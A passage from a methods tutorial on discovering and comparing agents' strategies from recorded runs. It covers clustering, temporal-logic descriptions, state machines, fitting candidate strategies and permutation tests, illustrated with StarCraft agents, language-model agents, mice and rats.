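The student therefore seems to have picked up some of its teacher's habits, which fits the earlier finding that both overuse the step from creating a file to running a test. But this is only one pair of agents. The two sets of tasks also cannot have matched exactly, because the comparison covers 284 runs of the teacher and 498 of the student, and differences between the tasks could have made the distance larger. There is little sign that imitating the teacher helped the student succeed, since its successful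 runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed runs shared 19.3%.

The divergence compares how often each agent takes each kind of action over all its runs, regardless of the situation. Two agents could both spend a fifth of their steps on testing, one before its first edit and the other after its last, and their testing would look identical by this measure. Comparing what they do in the same states would separate them, but two language-model agents rarely see exactly the same text after the first step. One solution is to define broader states from the log, such as "the last test failed and the agent has not edited anything since", and compare what each agent does next. As with playstyle distance, the result will depend on how broad those states are.

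## Grouping runs into strategies and describing each group

With a measure of how different runs are, an investigator can look for strategies that nobody listed in advance. The investigator groups similar runs, chooses the number of groups, checks that the groups reappear in other samples, describes what the runs in each group share, and tests the description on new runs.

Hierarchical clustering starts with every run in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. On the grid, it first merges the zigzags A and B under Levenshtein distance, but C and one of the zigzags under Hamming distance. Once groups contain several runs, the investigator also has to define the distance between groups. Complete linkage uses the largest distance between a run in one group and a run in the other, and single linkage uses the smallest.

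The merging continues until one group is left, so the investigator needs a rule for where to stop. The Calinski-Harabasz score rewards groups that are compact and far apart:

CH = ( *B* / (*k* − 1) ) / ( *W* / (*n* − *k*) )

Here *n* is the number of runs and *k* is the number of groups. *W* is the sum of the squared distances from each run to the centre of its group. *B* is the sum, over all runs, of the squared distance from the centre of the run's group to the centre of all runs. Suppose six runs contain 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13 test commands. The best split into two groups scores 150 and the best split into three scores 91, so the rule selects two groups. The score is undefined for a single group, so the method always gives at least two, even for an agent with only one strategy.

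### The SRI framework for StarCraft II

Sequeira and colleagues at SRI International built a pipeline that turns recorded runs into written descriptions of strategies. In their combat task, an army has to destroy an enemy command centre at the far end of a map. Each of the three lanes leading there has a 50% chance of being blocked, and artillery may defend the centre. Two guarded buildings stand along the way. If one of them is a Starport, capturing it produces aircraft that can fly over obstacles and that no enemy unit can shoot down.

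The researchers recorded 1,000 runs each of a hand-written expert, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and an agent that acted at random. The expert destroyed the command centre in 52% of its runs, the trained agent in 13% and the random agent in 4%. The expert followed known rules, so the researchers could compare the descriptions with those rules.

A program described each time step with 51 features. Of these, 26 concerned actions, such as whether ground units were advancing on the Starport, and 25 concerned conditions, such as whether an obstacle blocked the way. The pipeline then had four steps.

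1. **Summarise the order of actions.** The sequence graph transform looks at every pair of symbols *u* and *v*. It finds all the cases in which *u* comes before *v* and averages e^(−κ × gap), where the gap is the number of steps between them and κ was 1. In the sequence "edit, test, edit, test", the value is 0.26 for edit before test and 0.37 for test before edit. In "edit, edit, test, test", the values are 0.17 and 0, although the counts of each action are the same. The researchers used a variant that also separates runs of very different lengths.
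2. **Summarise the conditions.** For each condition, the program added up 0.99ᵗ over the steps *t* at which it held. A condition that held only at the start counts as 1, and one that held only at step 100 counts as 0.37.
3. **Cluster the runs.** The researchers joined the two summaries, which gave over 4,000 numbers per run, and applied hierarchical clustering with complete linkage to 900 runs of each agent. They tried 2 to 10 clusters, and the Calinski-Harabasz score was highest at four for both the expert and the trained agent.
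4. **Search for formulas.** For each cluster, a program looked for statements in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, that were true much more often than for the random agent.

The researchers watched replays to see what happened in each cluster.

| Agent | Runs | Typical course |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 245 | the way is blocked and there is no Starport; often destroys another building but usually loses its whole army |
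| Expert | 224 | stays put, or captures one building and then stops |
| Expert | 224 | the way is open; attacks the command centre directly |
| Expert | 207 | captures the Starport, then destroys the centre with aircraft while ground units wait |
| Trained | 535 | usually tries to capture a building, then wanders and avoids the enemy |
| Trained | 205 | loses its whole army while attacking a building |
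| Trained | 158 | captures the Starport, then destroys the centre with aircraft |
| Trained | 2 | too few runs to say |

The formulas use the operators F ("at some point"), X ("at the next step"), G ("always") and U ("until"). Because trained agents act with some randomness, the researchers softened "always" to "in at least a fraction *r* of the steps". They used two templates, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

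- F( condition AND X( G[*d*, *r*]( action ) ) ): at some point the condition holds, and over about the next *d* steps the agent takes the action at least a fraction *r* of the time.
- F( U[*r*]( action AND NOT goal, goal ) ): at some point the agent starts taking the action at least a fraction *r* of the time, until it reaches the goal.

A formula's score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of *p* from *q*, where *p* is the share of the cluster's runs in which the formula is true and *q* is the same share for the random agent's runs, provided that *p* is at least *q*. In the expert's aircraft cluster, "aircraft target the command centre until it is gone" was true in every run and in almost none of the random agent's. In the trained agent's corresponding cluster, "units attack until aircraft are present" was true in 99% of runs, compared with 3% of the random agent's.

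The best formulas broadly match the expert's rules, but a high score can mislead. One formula about attacking the command centre when the army has the advantage was true in only 2% of its cluster. Another, "ground units do nothing until aircraft are present", held in every run of the expert's aircraft cluster, even though ground units first had to capture the Starport. This formula can still be true because the period it describes may last only one step. The scores also compare each cluster only with random play, not with the other clusters, so the destruction of the command centre was the top result for three of the expert's four clusters.

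### When a cluster reflects the task

A cluster may reflect the task the agent faced rather than the strategy it chose. The expert always follows the same list of rules, so the map largely determines which cluster a run falls into. For the cautious cluster, the highest-scoring condition was the absence of a Starport, which depends mostly on the map. It held in 72% of the cluster's runs and 54% of the random agent's.

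*Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from the company Rival, measured how strongly tasks shape behaviour. Four language models, all in the same harness, checked 2,737 warnings from code-scanning tools. The average similarity in the mix of behaviours, where 1 means identical, was 0.58 between two models working on the same warning and 0.29 for one model working on two different warnings. Clustering such runs across tasks would therefore sort them largely by task.

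The simplest remedy is to cluster runs of one task at a time. If there are too few runs for that, the investigator can check how well the task's settings alone predict the cluster, and compare each cluster with other agents' runs on the same tasks. The three StarCraft agents played the same 1,000 scenarios, so the researchers could have scored each cluster's formulas against random play in only that cluster's scenarios. A formula that described only the map would then have scored close to zero.

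### Checking the groups and their descriptions

To check stability, the investigator repeatedly clusters a random half of the runs and compares the new groups with the old ones, often using the adjusted Rand index. The index is based on how many pairs of runs are together in both groupings or apart in both. It is corrected for chance, so 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The trained agent's cluster of two runs would be hard to reproduce, since a random half of the 900 runs would contain both of them only a quarter of the time.

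If the claim is meant to apply to new tasks, leaving out whole tasks is better than leaving out single runs. A stable grouping can still be wrong, because clusters that reflect the map would also reappear in every sample.

The descriptions need their own test, because with so many possible formulas, some will fit a small cluster by luck. The first StarCraft template alone allows at least 78,000 formulas, given its 15 durations, 4 fractions, 26 actions and at least 50 conditions and negated conditions. A fair test would assign new runs to the existing clusters and check whether each formula is true more often inside its cluster than outside. The researchers set aside a tenth of the runs for evaluation, but the clusters and formulas they published come from the other 900.

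Reporting how many runs support each formula would also help to catch errors. The formulas printed for the trained agent's cluster of 205 runs seem to belong to its cluster of two runs. According to one formula, the agent destroyed both guarded buildings in every run of the cluster, but it did so in only about 50 of its 1,000 runs (5%). The researchers interpreted these formulas as a tactic of destroying a building and then approaching the command centre, but that interpretation may be based on just two runs.

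Sequeira and colleagues themselves warn that clusters of whole runs may not correspond to strategies, because goal-directed behaviour may take up only part of a run. They had begun to try looking for short tactics across all the runs first, then combining them into strategies.

### Strategies as events that lead to a goal

Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce (2023), in *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games*, define a strategy as a partial sequence of events that leads to a chosen event, such as killing a ghost in Pacman. This definition leaves out most of what happens in a run. They collected 100 runs in which a trained agent killed a ghost and 100 in which a random agent did not kill one. They ended each of the trained agent's runs at the kill, and shortened the random agent's runs where necessary because longer runs contain more events of every kind.

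Each event's score is the difference between its frequencies in the two sets. In the researchers' worked example, collecting a power-up occurs in all of the successful runs and 20% of the others, so it scores 0.8, while ordinary moves score 0. The researchers dropped events that scored below 0.1. For each remaining event, they grouped all the successful runs that contained it, so one run can belong to several groups. Within each group, they compared the shortest run with every other run by local alignment, a method biologists use to find similar stretches of DNA. The events that matched, in order, became a candidate strategy.

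The researchers repeated the whole procedure 50 times, which tests how stable its results are. "Collect a power-up, kill a ghost" appeared every time. The results were less clear in a dungeon game, where the player needs a key to unlock a door. "Collect key, unlock door" appeared in 68% of repeats, while a longer version that also involved collecting a sword and killing a monster appeared in all of them. The trained agent earned points for killing monsters and killed them far more often than the random agent did, so the method counted these kills as part of unlocking the door. Comparing the trained agent's successful runs with its own unsuccessful ones would probably remove some of these extra events.

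Small samples made the problem worse. When the chosen event was killing a monster, collecting the key had an average score of 0.75 with 10 runs in each set and 0.22 with 200.

### Summarising runs as a state machine

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) summarise many runs in a single finite-state machine, a diagram of states joined by arrows that show how often the agent moves from one state to the next. They recorded 20 runs of a language-model agent on each of 12 command-line tasks, with at most 20 turns per run. A language model proposed categories for the agent's actions and the computer's replies, merged those that meant the same thing, and then labelled every step.

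An algorithm called Alergia builds a separate machine for each task. It arranges the labelled runs in a tree, where runs share a branch until they differ. It then merges points from which the runs continue in statistically similar ways, and converts the counts into probabilities.

This can reveal differences between steps that share a label. Suppose many coding runs follow the sequence "search, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit". A table of transitions would show that the agent edits after half of its tests and submits after the other half. With enough runs, Alergia would keep two "test" states, one always followed by an edit and the other always followed by submission.

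The machines can be large, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also simplified them. They reduced one machine from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success. They reduced another from 41 states to 7 by keeping the most likely arrows and merging states that the agent could move between in both directions. They note that the second method can hide important steps, and here it absorbed a step that mattered for success into a larger state.

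The probabilities are rough, because 20 runs of at most 20 turns give at most 400 steps, or about seven for each of the 57 states. Each state combines an action with the computer's reply, so a fork in the diagram may come from different replies rather than a different choice by the agent.

Dar drew similar diagrams from far more data, 87,140 steps in 10,515 runs. Dar's system, Taxi, clusters single steps by their text vectors, much as Gill and colleagues did. An AI agent then reads examples from the centre and edge of each group, splits groups that mix different activities, merges near-duplicates, and names the groups only once their membership is settled. The cost stays low because no language model has to read every step.

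Clustering the vectors grouped steps mainly by subject, such as database queries or web forms. Rules that matched patterns in the text grouped them by behaviour, such as tracing data or recovering from an error, and produced 29 categories. Only the grouping by behaviour is much use for comparing strategies.

Dar tested the resulting diagrams on runs not used to build them. Knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, and also knowing the previous behaviour removed at most another 0.02. For these agents, a simple table of transitions therefore lost little by ignoring the previous behaviour. Clustering by vectors can misclassify steps in new runs, because it assigns every step to the nearest existing group even if the agent is doing something new. Dar warns that old categories can misrepresent behaviour as it changes.

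### Counting strategies in training research

Some researchers count strategies to find out whether training narrows or widens what an agent does. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks. One agent received only the usual training, while another also earned credit for visiting different places from one run to the next. Each agent then tried eight times to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, and all 16 attempts succeeded.

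The ordinary agent searched the countertop and then the dresser in seven runs, and the countertop and then the toilet in one. The other agent went straight to the toilet in three runs, searched the countertop and then the toilet in four, and searched the countertop and then the dresser in one. The number of routes rose from two to three with the addition of the direct route, and the other two routes changed in frequency.

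Eight runs are too few for a reliable count, since a route that an agent takes one time in eight would be missing from 34% of eight-run samples. The researchers also trained each version only once and presented this task as an illustration, so the result is weak evidence of how much the training method usually adds.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define strategies by how runs affect each other during training. They studied language models that solve mathematics problems, where a run is one written solution. For runs *i* and *j*, they calculate

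*K*ᵢⱼ = *U*ᵢ · *U*ⱼ

where *U*ᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of run *i*, a list of how much each of the model's weights affects it. If *K*ᵢⱼ is positive, a small training step that makes run *j* more likely also makes run *i* more likely. Two runs are neighbours if their *K* is positive and they have similar values of *K* with all the other runs examined. They belong to the same strategy only if they have exactly the same neighbours.

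This rule can split runs that other methods would group. Suppose run 1 is a neighbour of run 2, and run 2 of run 3, but runs 1 and 3 are not neighbours. All three have different sets of neighbours, so they count as three strategies. If neighbours were instead treated as runs close enough to merge, single linkage would form one group and complete linkage two. Without run 3, runs 1 and 2 would count as one strategy, so examining one more run can raise the number of strategies from one to three.

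Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, common training algorithms concentrate nearly all of a model's probability on one such strategy. Calculating the groups throughout training is impractical, so their own training method uses named solution methods instead. To support this substitution, they had a language model label the method in each correct solution and found that solutions with the same method tended to reinforce each other much more than solutions with different methods. This supports a link between the two definitions, but it doesn't show that they always give the same count.

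The 16 spray-bottle runs show how much a count can depend on the definition.

| What two runs must share to count as one strategy | Strategies in the 16 runs |
|---|---|
| the places visited, in order | 3 (8, 5 and 3 runs) |
| the share of each type of action, such as going, taking or opening | 2 (13 and 3 runs) |
| the events "take bottle, open cabinet, place bottle" | 1 |
| their effects on each other in training | actions alone cannot tell |

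Counting by type of action merges the two longer routes, because both involve the same numbers of moves and other actions. Counting by events merges all the routes, because the agents differed only in how they searched for the bottle. The definition based on training could split runs with identical actions if the model's written reasoning differed, and its count can change as the weights change. It suits questions about what further training will do, but it can't be applied to an agent whose weights are hidden.

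If an agent makes three independent two-way choices in a row, its state machine has eight possible routes. An investigator could count these as eight strategies or describe the agent as having three separate habits. The second description is usually more useful, because a fourth choice would double the number of routes but add only one habit.

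## Matching the actions to a list of candidate strategies

Clustering looks for strategies in the runs themselves. An investigator can also start with a list of candidate rules and compute how well each one predicts the agent's next action. Psychologists and neuroscientists developed most of these methods to study how animals and people choose between a few options. The methods need only a record of choices and outcomes, so they also work for artificial agents.

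Suppose an agent chooses left or right six times:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | L | L | R | R | L | L |
| Outcome | win | lose | win | lose | win | win |

The win-stay, lose-shift strategy, which repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss, doesn't predict the first choice but predicts the other five correctly. "Two left, two right, repeat" fits all six choices. "Always left" gets the third and fourth wrong.

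Agents make occasional errors, so one miss shouldn't rule out a strategy. A simple assumption is that the agent follows its rule with probability 1 − ε and does the opposite with probability ε. The likelihood of the choices under a rule is then

(1 − ε)^hits × ε^misses

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of each candidate rule by its prior probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table uses ε = 0.1, equal priors and choices 2 to 6, for which every rule makes a prediction. It also includes an agent that flips a coin.

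| Rule | Hits | Likelihood | Probability | Seventh choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 of 5 | 0.590 | 48.4% | L |
| Two left, two right | 5 of 5 | 0.590 | 48.4% | R |
| Coin flip | – | 0.031 | 2.6% | either |
| Always left | 3 of 5 | 0.007 | 0.6% | L |

"Always left" does worse than a coin flip, and the top two rules are tied. The seventh choice separates them. If it is L, the probability of win-stay, lose-shift rises to 87% and that of "two left, two right" falls to 10%. The calculation assumes that one of the four rules is correct, so these probabilities only compare the rules on the list with each other.

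### Estimating the shares of several strategies

With many runs, an investigator can estimate what share of them follows each strategy. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) did this for GPT-5.2 and human partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always pays more for the individual, but both do better if both cooperate. The list had six strategies, including "always cooperate", "tit-for-tat", which copies the partner's last move, and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. The method looks for the shares *π*ₖ and the error rate ε that maximise

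Σᵢ ln( Σₖ *π*ₖ (1 − ε)^hitsᵢₖ ε^missesᵢₖ )

where *i* is a player and *k* a strategy.

The estimated share of tit-for-tat in GPT-5.2's play was 90% when the players could not chat, 64% when they chatted before every round, and 47% when they chatted only at the start. In the last case, grim trigger accounted for another 43%. The study does not conclude that chatting changed GPT-5.2's strategy. Five of the six strategies cooperate until somebody defects, so they can be told apart only in rounds after a defection. Such rounds made up 46.5% of the total without chat but only about 16% with it. The estimates therefore depend partly on what the human partners did.

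Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a classifier on simulated play from four known strategies, instead of calculating likelihoods, and applied it to language models. It was about 94% accurate on simulated play in which 5% of the moves were random errors. The language models' games lasted only ten rounds, so several strategies often fitted the same game, and the researchers added rules to list every strategy that fitted. They analysed only games in which the classifier gave one strategy a probability above 0.9, and set the rest aside as possible new behaviour. But low confidence can also mean that two listed strategies fit equally well, and a strategy missing from the list can still be classified with high confidence, because the classifier has to divide all its probability among the four.

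### Tracking a strategy that changes

An agent that is still learning may change its strategy during a run. Maggi, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking subjects' strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution*, developed a method that updates its estimate after every choice. For each strategy, it keeps a running total *s* of choices that fit and a total *f* of choices that don't. If *x* is 1 when the latest choice fits and 0 when it doesn't, the update is

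*s* ← γ*s* + *x*

*f* ← γ*f* + (1 − *x*)

The decay rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes old evidence count for less. The probability that the agent's choice fits the strategy then has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *f*, which peaks at *s*/(*s* + *f*). More evidence makes the distribution narrower. If a strategy makes no prediction, as with win-stay after a loss, the totals *s* and *f* stay the same.

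Maggi and colleagues treat win-stay and lose-shift as separate strategies. In the six-choice example with γ = 0.9, win-stay fits choices 2, 4 and 6, giving *s* = 2.71, and lose-shift fits choices 3 and 5, giving *s* = 1.9. Both distributions peak at 1, with slightly more evidence for win-stay. "Always left" peaks at 0.67. Unlike the probabilities in the earlier table, the peaks don't have to add up to 1, because the method scores each strategy separately.

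The decay rate determines how quickly the method detects a change in strategy. Suppose an agent chooses left 100 times and then switches to always choosing right. Without decay (γ = 1), "always right" needs another 100 choices to catch up with "always left". With γ = 0.9, the totals can never add up to more than 10, and "always right" overtakes on the seventh choice. With γ = 0.5, it ties after one choice, but a single stray choice can lower a perfect score from 1 to 0.5, compared with 0.9 when γ = 0.9.

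Maggi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that used five strategies and switched every 100 choices. They gave the method eight candidate strategies, including the five the agent used. Without decay, it detected none of the switches. With the decay rate γ at about 0.9 or less, it detected each switch within ten choices, and at the best decay rates it identified the correct strategy on more than 88% of choices.

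Scoring win-stay and lose-shift separately is also useful for language models. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) had three models choose repeatedly between two options with equal chances of reward. With settings that allowed little randomness, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after about 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. They almost never switched after a win, so win-stay would score close to 1. But the models usually stayed after losses too, so "repeat the last choice" describes them better.

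### Mice that mix strategies

In *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning*, Le, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) trained 21 mice to turn a wheel left or right. One direction always earned a reward and the other never did. The rewarded direction usually reversed after 15 to 25 trials, without any signal. A mouse using win-stay, lose-shift would make one error after each reversal and be right 93–96% of the time, but after 30 days of training the mice were right 62% of the time on average.

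The usual analysis averages the trials after each reversal and fits a single curve, which can describe behaviour that never happened. Suppose a mouse switches direction on the second trial after half of the reversals and on the tenth trial after the other half. On average, it is right half the time on trials 2 to 9, so it seems to be guessing, even though it makes one clean switch after each reversal.

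To test for such mixtures, Le and colleagues fitted one curve to each mouse's last five sessions and simulated a mouse that always followed that curve. In 20 of the 21 mice, real performance varied more from block to block (a block is the set of trials between two reversals) than simulated performance did.

They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the mouse is in one of several unobserved states during each block. Each state has its own curve, with three parameters for how soon the mouse switches, how abruptly, and how often it still makes errors afterwards. The model also has a probability of moving from each state to each other state between blocks. The likelihood of the choices adds up all the possible sequences of states:

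P(choices) = Σ P(*z*₁) P(choices₁ | *z*₁) P(*z*₂ | *z*₁) P(choices₂ | *z*₂) …

Here *z*₁ is the state in the first block and choices₁ are the choices made in it. The researchers chose the number of states by fitting the model to some of the blocks and testing how well it predicted the others. On a simulated agent with three known states, the method recovered the number of states, their curves and the probabilities of moving between them.

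The real mice had between two and six states each. They all had some nearly random blocks and some blocks of fast, accurate switching, and 17 also had states in between.

Le and colleagues also tried to identify the algorithm behind each state. The candidates were Q-learning, which adjusts the estimated value of an action after each outcome, and inference, in which the animal works out which side is currently rewarded. By this analysis, inference accounted for about 9% of blocks in the first five days and 22% on day 30, so even trained mice mostly seemed to use Q-learning.

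This last step is less certain. A classifier put 88% of simulated agents in the correct group out of six, compared with 17% by chance. But the researchers had formed the groups by clustering features of the agents' switching curves, and the classifier used the same curves, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve. Each simulated agent also used one of the two algorithms, so the test could not show how the classifier would group a mouse that used a third.

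### When the true strategy is not on the list

Comparing candidate strategies can identify the best one on the list even if all of them are wrong. Maggi and colleagues found an example of this when 20 people had to learn to avoid a symbol that usually cost them money. Five of them appeared to have learned this by the end of 30 trials. But when the researchers added strategies based on the symbols' positions on the screen, these seemed to explain the five people's choices better. The five had probably been choosing by position, which happened to match the correct choice in the last few trials.

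A strategy's score can give some warning that the true strategy is missing from the list. In the test with the simulated agent, "alternate between left and right" scored about 0.75 when the agent was switching only after losses. The two rules agree after every loss and about half the time after a win. For tasks with *n* options, Maggi and colleagues calculated that if no exploratory strategy on the list scores above 1 − 1/*n*, the true one is missing. The threshold is 0.5 for two options, and an agent that chooses at random would also score about 0.5. A score between the threshold and 1 suggests a partial match.

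In *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, Ma and Hermundstad (2024) measured how much a handwritten list can leave out. In their task, an animal looks for food at two ports whose chances of reward change over time. They described each strategy as a small program with a few internal states. Each state specifies a port to try, and the outcome determines the next state. Win-stay, lose-shift needs two states, "try left" and "try right", and changes state only after a loss. With a third state, the program could wait for two losses in a row before leaving the left port.

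Of the 268,536 different programs with up to five states, 4,230 earned more than win-stay, lose-shift. Researchers often derive their candidate strategies from Bayesian inference, in which the animal updates a belief about which port is better. Only 58 of the 4,230 had a structure that approximated such a belief, so a list based on Bayesian inference would have missed almost 99% of the better programs.

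The practical problem is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because most of the good programs were hard to tell apart by their behaviour. If strategies are classes of trajectories, programs that produce the same trajectories count as one strategy. Still, about one in eight good programs was clearly distinguishable from the other good programs and also behaved differently from the Bayesian ones. The counts also depend on the task. Ma and Hermundstad chose settings that left plenty of room to improve on win-stay, lose-shift, and there is less room when the chances of reward change more often.

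### Reanalysing a trained agent in the two-stage task

An incomplete list can also lead researchers to misread a trained network. Psychologists use the two-stage task to distinguish two kinds of learning. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the original version, in which a player first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second-stage state, but 30% of the time it leads to the other option's state. The player makes another choice there and may receive a reward. Simpler versions leave out the second choice.

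Suppose option 1 leads to the state that option 2 is more likely to reach, and the player wins. A model-free learner repeats actions that were followed by reward, so it becomes more likely to choose option 1 again. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of the transitions and switches to option 2 to get back to the rewarding state. Researchers have therefore often treated this switch as a sign of model-based learning.

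The table adds a third strategy, for versions in which one second-stage state is better than the other and which one is better sometimes changes. The player infers which state is currently better and chooses the option that usually leads there.

| Last trial | Model-free | Model-based | Inferring the better state |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual state, reward | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| other state, reward | repeat | switch | switch |
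| usual state, no reward | switch | switch | switch |
| other state, no reward | switch | repeat | repeat |

The last two columns are the same, so this pattern alone cannot distinguish the two strategies. Even model-free learning is hard to rule out. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) used simulations to show that some model-free strategies can look model-based under certain conditions.

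Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, examined a network trained to earn rewards in a two-stage task. Earlier researchers had interpreted the behaviour of such agents as model-based. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in the agent's preference after each kind of outcome against its preference beforehand. They measured preference as the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of choosing option 1.

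This plot can distinguish learners that make the same switches. In a simpler task without the second stage, for example, a model-free learner changed its preference most when a reward was unexpected, while a Bayesian learner with a strong belief hardly changed its preference. In the two-stage task, the trained agent's plot resembled that of a player inferring the better state, not that of a model-based learner. The match was not exact, because the agent's response also depended slightly on earlier outcomes. The analysis requires the agent's action probabilities, which someone with only recorded choices would first have to estimate.

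For animals, Ji-An and colleagues estimated these probabilities by training a very small recurrent network, with one to four units, to predict each animal's next choice. On trials not used for training, the networks predicted better than any of the more than 30 established models they tried. When a flexible model predicts new choices better than everything on the list, the list is probably missing something. The networks can also help researchers find what to add. In one monkey's data, the value of an unrewarded option seemed to drift towards that of the other option. Adding this drift to a standard model made it predict almost as well as the network. However, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the listed models, unless the researchers also used data from other animals.

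### Letting a program write the list

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The programs predicted the rock-paper-scissors moves of people and four language models playing against simple bots. They scored higher for accurate predictions and for short, simple code. For every type of player, the best program predicted new games better than an established model of human play that the researchers had adapted to the game.

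For each player, Wang and colleagues then chose the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one. The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B tracked how often the opponent played each move. Those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash tracked how often each move followed the opponent's previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 was even more detailed. To see how similar the players were, the researchers refitted each program's parameters to the other players' data. Each program for the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted the other two models' moves almost as well as its own model's, but the program for people predicted every language model's moves less well.

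The researchers treat these programs as hypotheses, not proof of how the players decide. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that automated search can produce different programs that behave identically. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) try to reduce this problem by rejecting invalid models and removing redundant parameters during the search.

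### Checking the match

An investigator should run the same analysis on an agent that chooses at random, because random choices will sometimes match a strategy by luck. With eight candidates and 200 choices between two options, a random agent will produce on average three stretches of nine consecutive choices that perfectly match a candidate, counting overlapping stretches.

Bähner, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*, used this check on rats that chose between two levers while lights and sounds gave possible clues. Their method looked for stretches of trials that fitted one of eight simple strategies better than chance and the other seven. It assigned significantly more trials to these strategies for untrained rats than for a simulated random agent, even though the rats' rewards were random too. Six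 strategies that were more complex did no better for the rats than for randomised data, so there was no evidence that the rats used them.

The next check is to simulate agents that follow each listed strategy and see whether the analysis identifies them correctly. Bähner and colleagues found that their method detected more than 80% of simulated sequences that lasted at least nine trials, so it could easily miss shorter ones. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) ran a similar check by fitting the same models of choice to language models, people and standard algorithms for choosing between uncertain rewards. An algorithm that favours uncertain options received a high estimate for that tendency, which suggests that the estimates can be interpreted as intended.

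The simulated runs should match the real ones in number and length, with similar opponents or rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, if simulated partners defected more often than the real ones, the strategies would look easier to distinguish than they were in the real games. If the analysis regularly confuses two strategies, the investigator should report their combined share.

Finally, the investigator should report what share of each agent's actions no candidate explains. Bähner and colleagues could not assign about 36% of the rats' trials to any strategy. If the list explains 90% of one agent's actions and 60% of another's, the second agent may be using a strategy that nobody listed. Reading the unexplained stretches may suggest a new candidate, which the investigator can test on new runs.

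## Testing whether two agents differ, and identifying an agent by its actions

Any two finite sets of runs will probably differ, even if the same agent produced both. If an agent crosses the grid by route A in half its runs and by route C in the other half, two sets of ten runs will contain different numbers of A's 82% of the time. Most measures of distance are never negative, so this noise can only push them above zero. To interpret a distance between two agents, an investigator therefore needs to know what distance to expect between two samples from one agent.

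Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew separate sets of 25 runs from each of three agent systems and compared how often each kind of action occurred, using the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence). Two sets from the same agent were typically 0.06 to 0.07 apart, while sets from different agents were 0.15 to 0.24 apart. The gap is far too large to be sampling noise, but the runs came from separate collections, so different tasks may explain part of it.

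### The permutation test

The permutation test turns this comparison into a probability. If it makes no difference which agent produced a run, the agents' names are arbitrary labels, and shuffling them should produce gaps about as large as the real one. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the gap between the two agents.
2. Pool all the runs and deal the labels out again at random, keeping the group sizes the same.
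3. Recompute the gap, and repeat many times.
4. Report the share of labellings, including the real one, that give a gap at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

Suppose agent X ran the tests 2, 3 and 4 times in its three runs, and agent Y ran them 7, 8 and 9 times. The averages are 5 apart. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six runs to X, and two of them give a gap of 5: the real assignment and the one in which X and Y swap all their runs. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10. This is the lowest p-value possible with three runs per agent, however much the agents differ, if the measure of the gap stays the same when X and Y are swapped.

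| Runs per agent | Possible labellings | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With more runs, there are too many labellings to try them all, so researchers use a random sample. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) used 5,000 random labellings plus the real one, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/5,001.

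The gap can be almost any measure. *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models* (2026) compared maps of where agents went in a simulated escape room, using the Jensen-Shannon distance and 3,000 shuffles. For runs that the investigator has compared by edit distance, a convenient choice is the energy distance:

E = 2 × (average distance between the agents' runs) − (average distance within the first agent's runs) − (average distance within the second's)

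If two identical agents each choose A and C equally often, the average distance is 2 both within and between them, so E is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. For the agents that choose A in 90% and 10% of their runs, E is 6.56 − 0.72 − 0.72 = 5.12. The calculation also takes little compute. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) points out that the distances need computing only once, because each shuffle changes only the labels.

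The investigator has to shuffle whole runs, not the steps inside them. Suppose an agent tests constantly in half its runs and never in the other half. Two recordings of this agent may well contain one run of each kind, and shuffling their hundreds of single steps would make the agent appear to differ from itself. *Unraveling phenotypic variation in multiscale behavioral dynamics* (2026) pools and redraws single transitions between states to estimate how far apart two recordings of one process would be. This is reasonable if each step depends only on the state before it, but not if runs differ as wholes. Ten runs from each of two agents give 100 distances between the agents, but these distances are not independent because they come from only 20 runs. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole trials when it estimates the uncertainty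 of an average distance.

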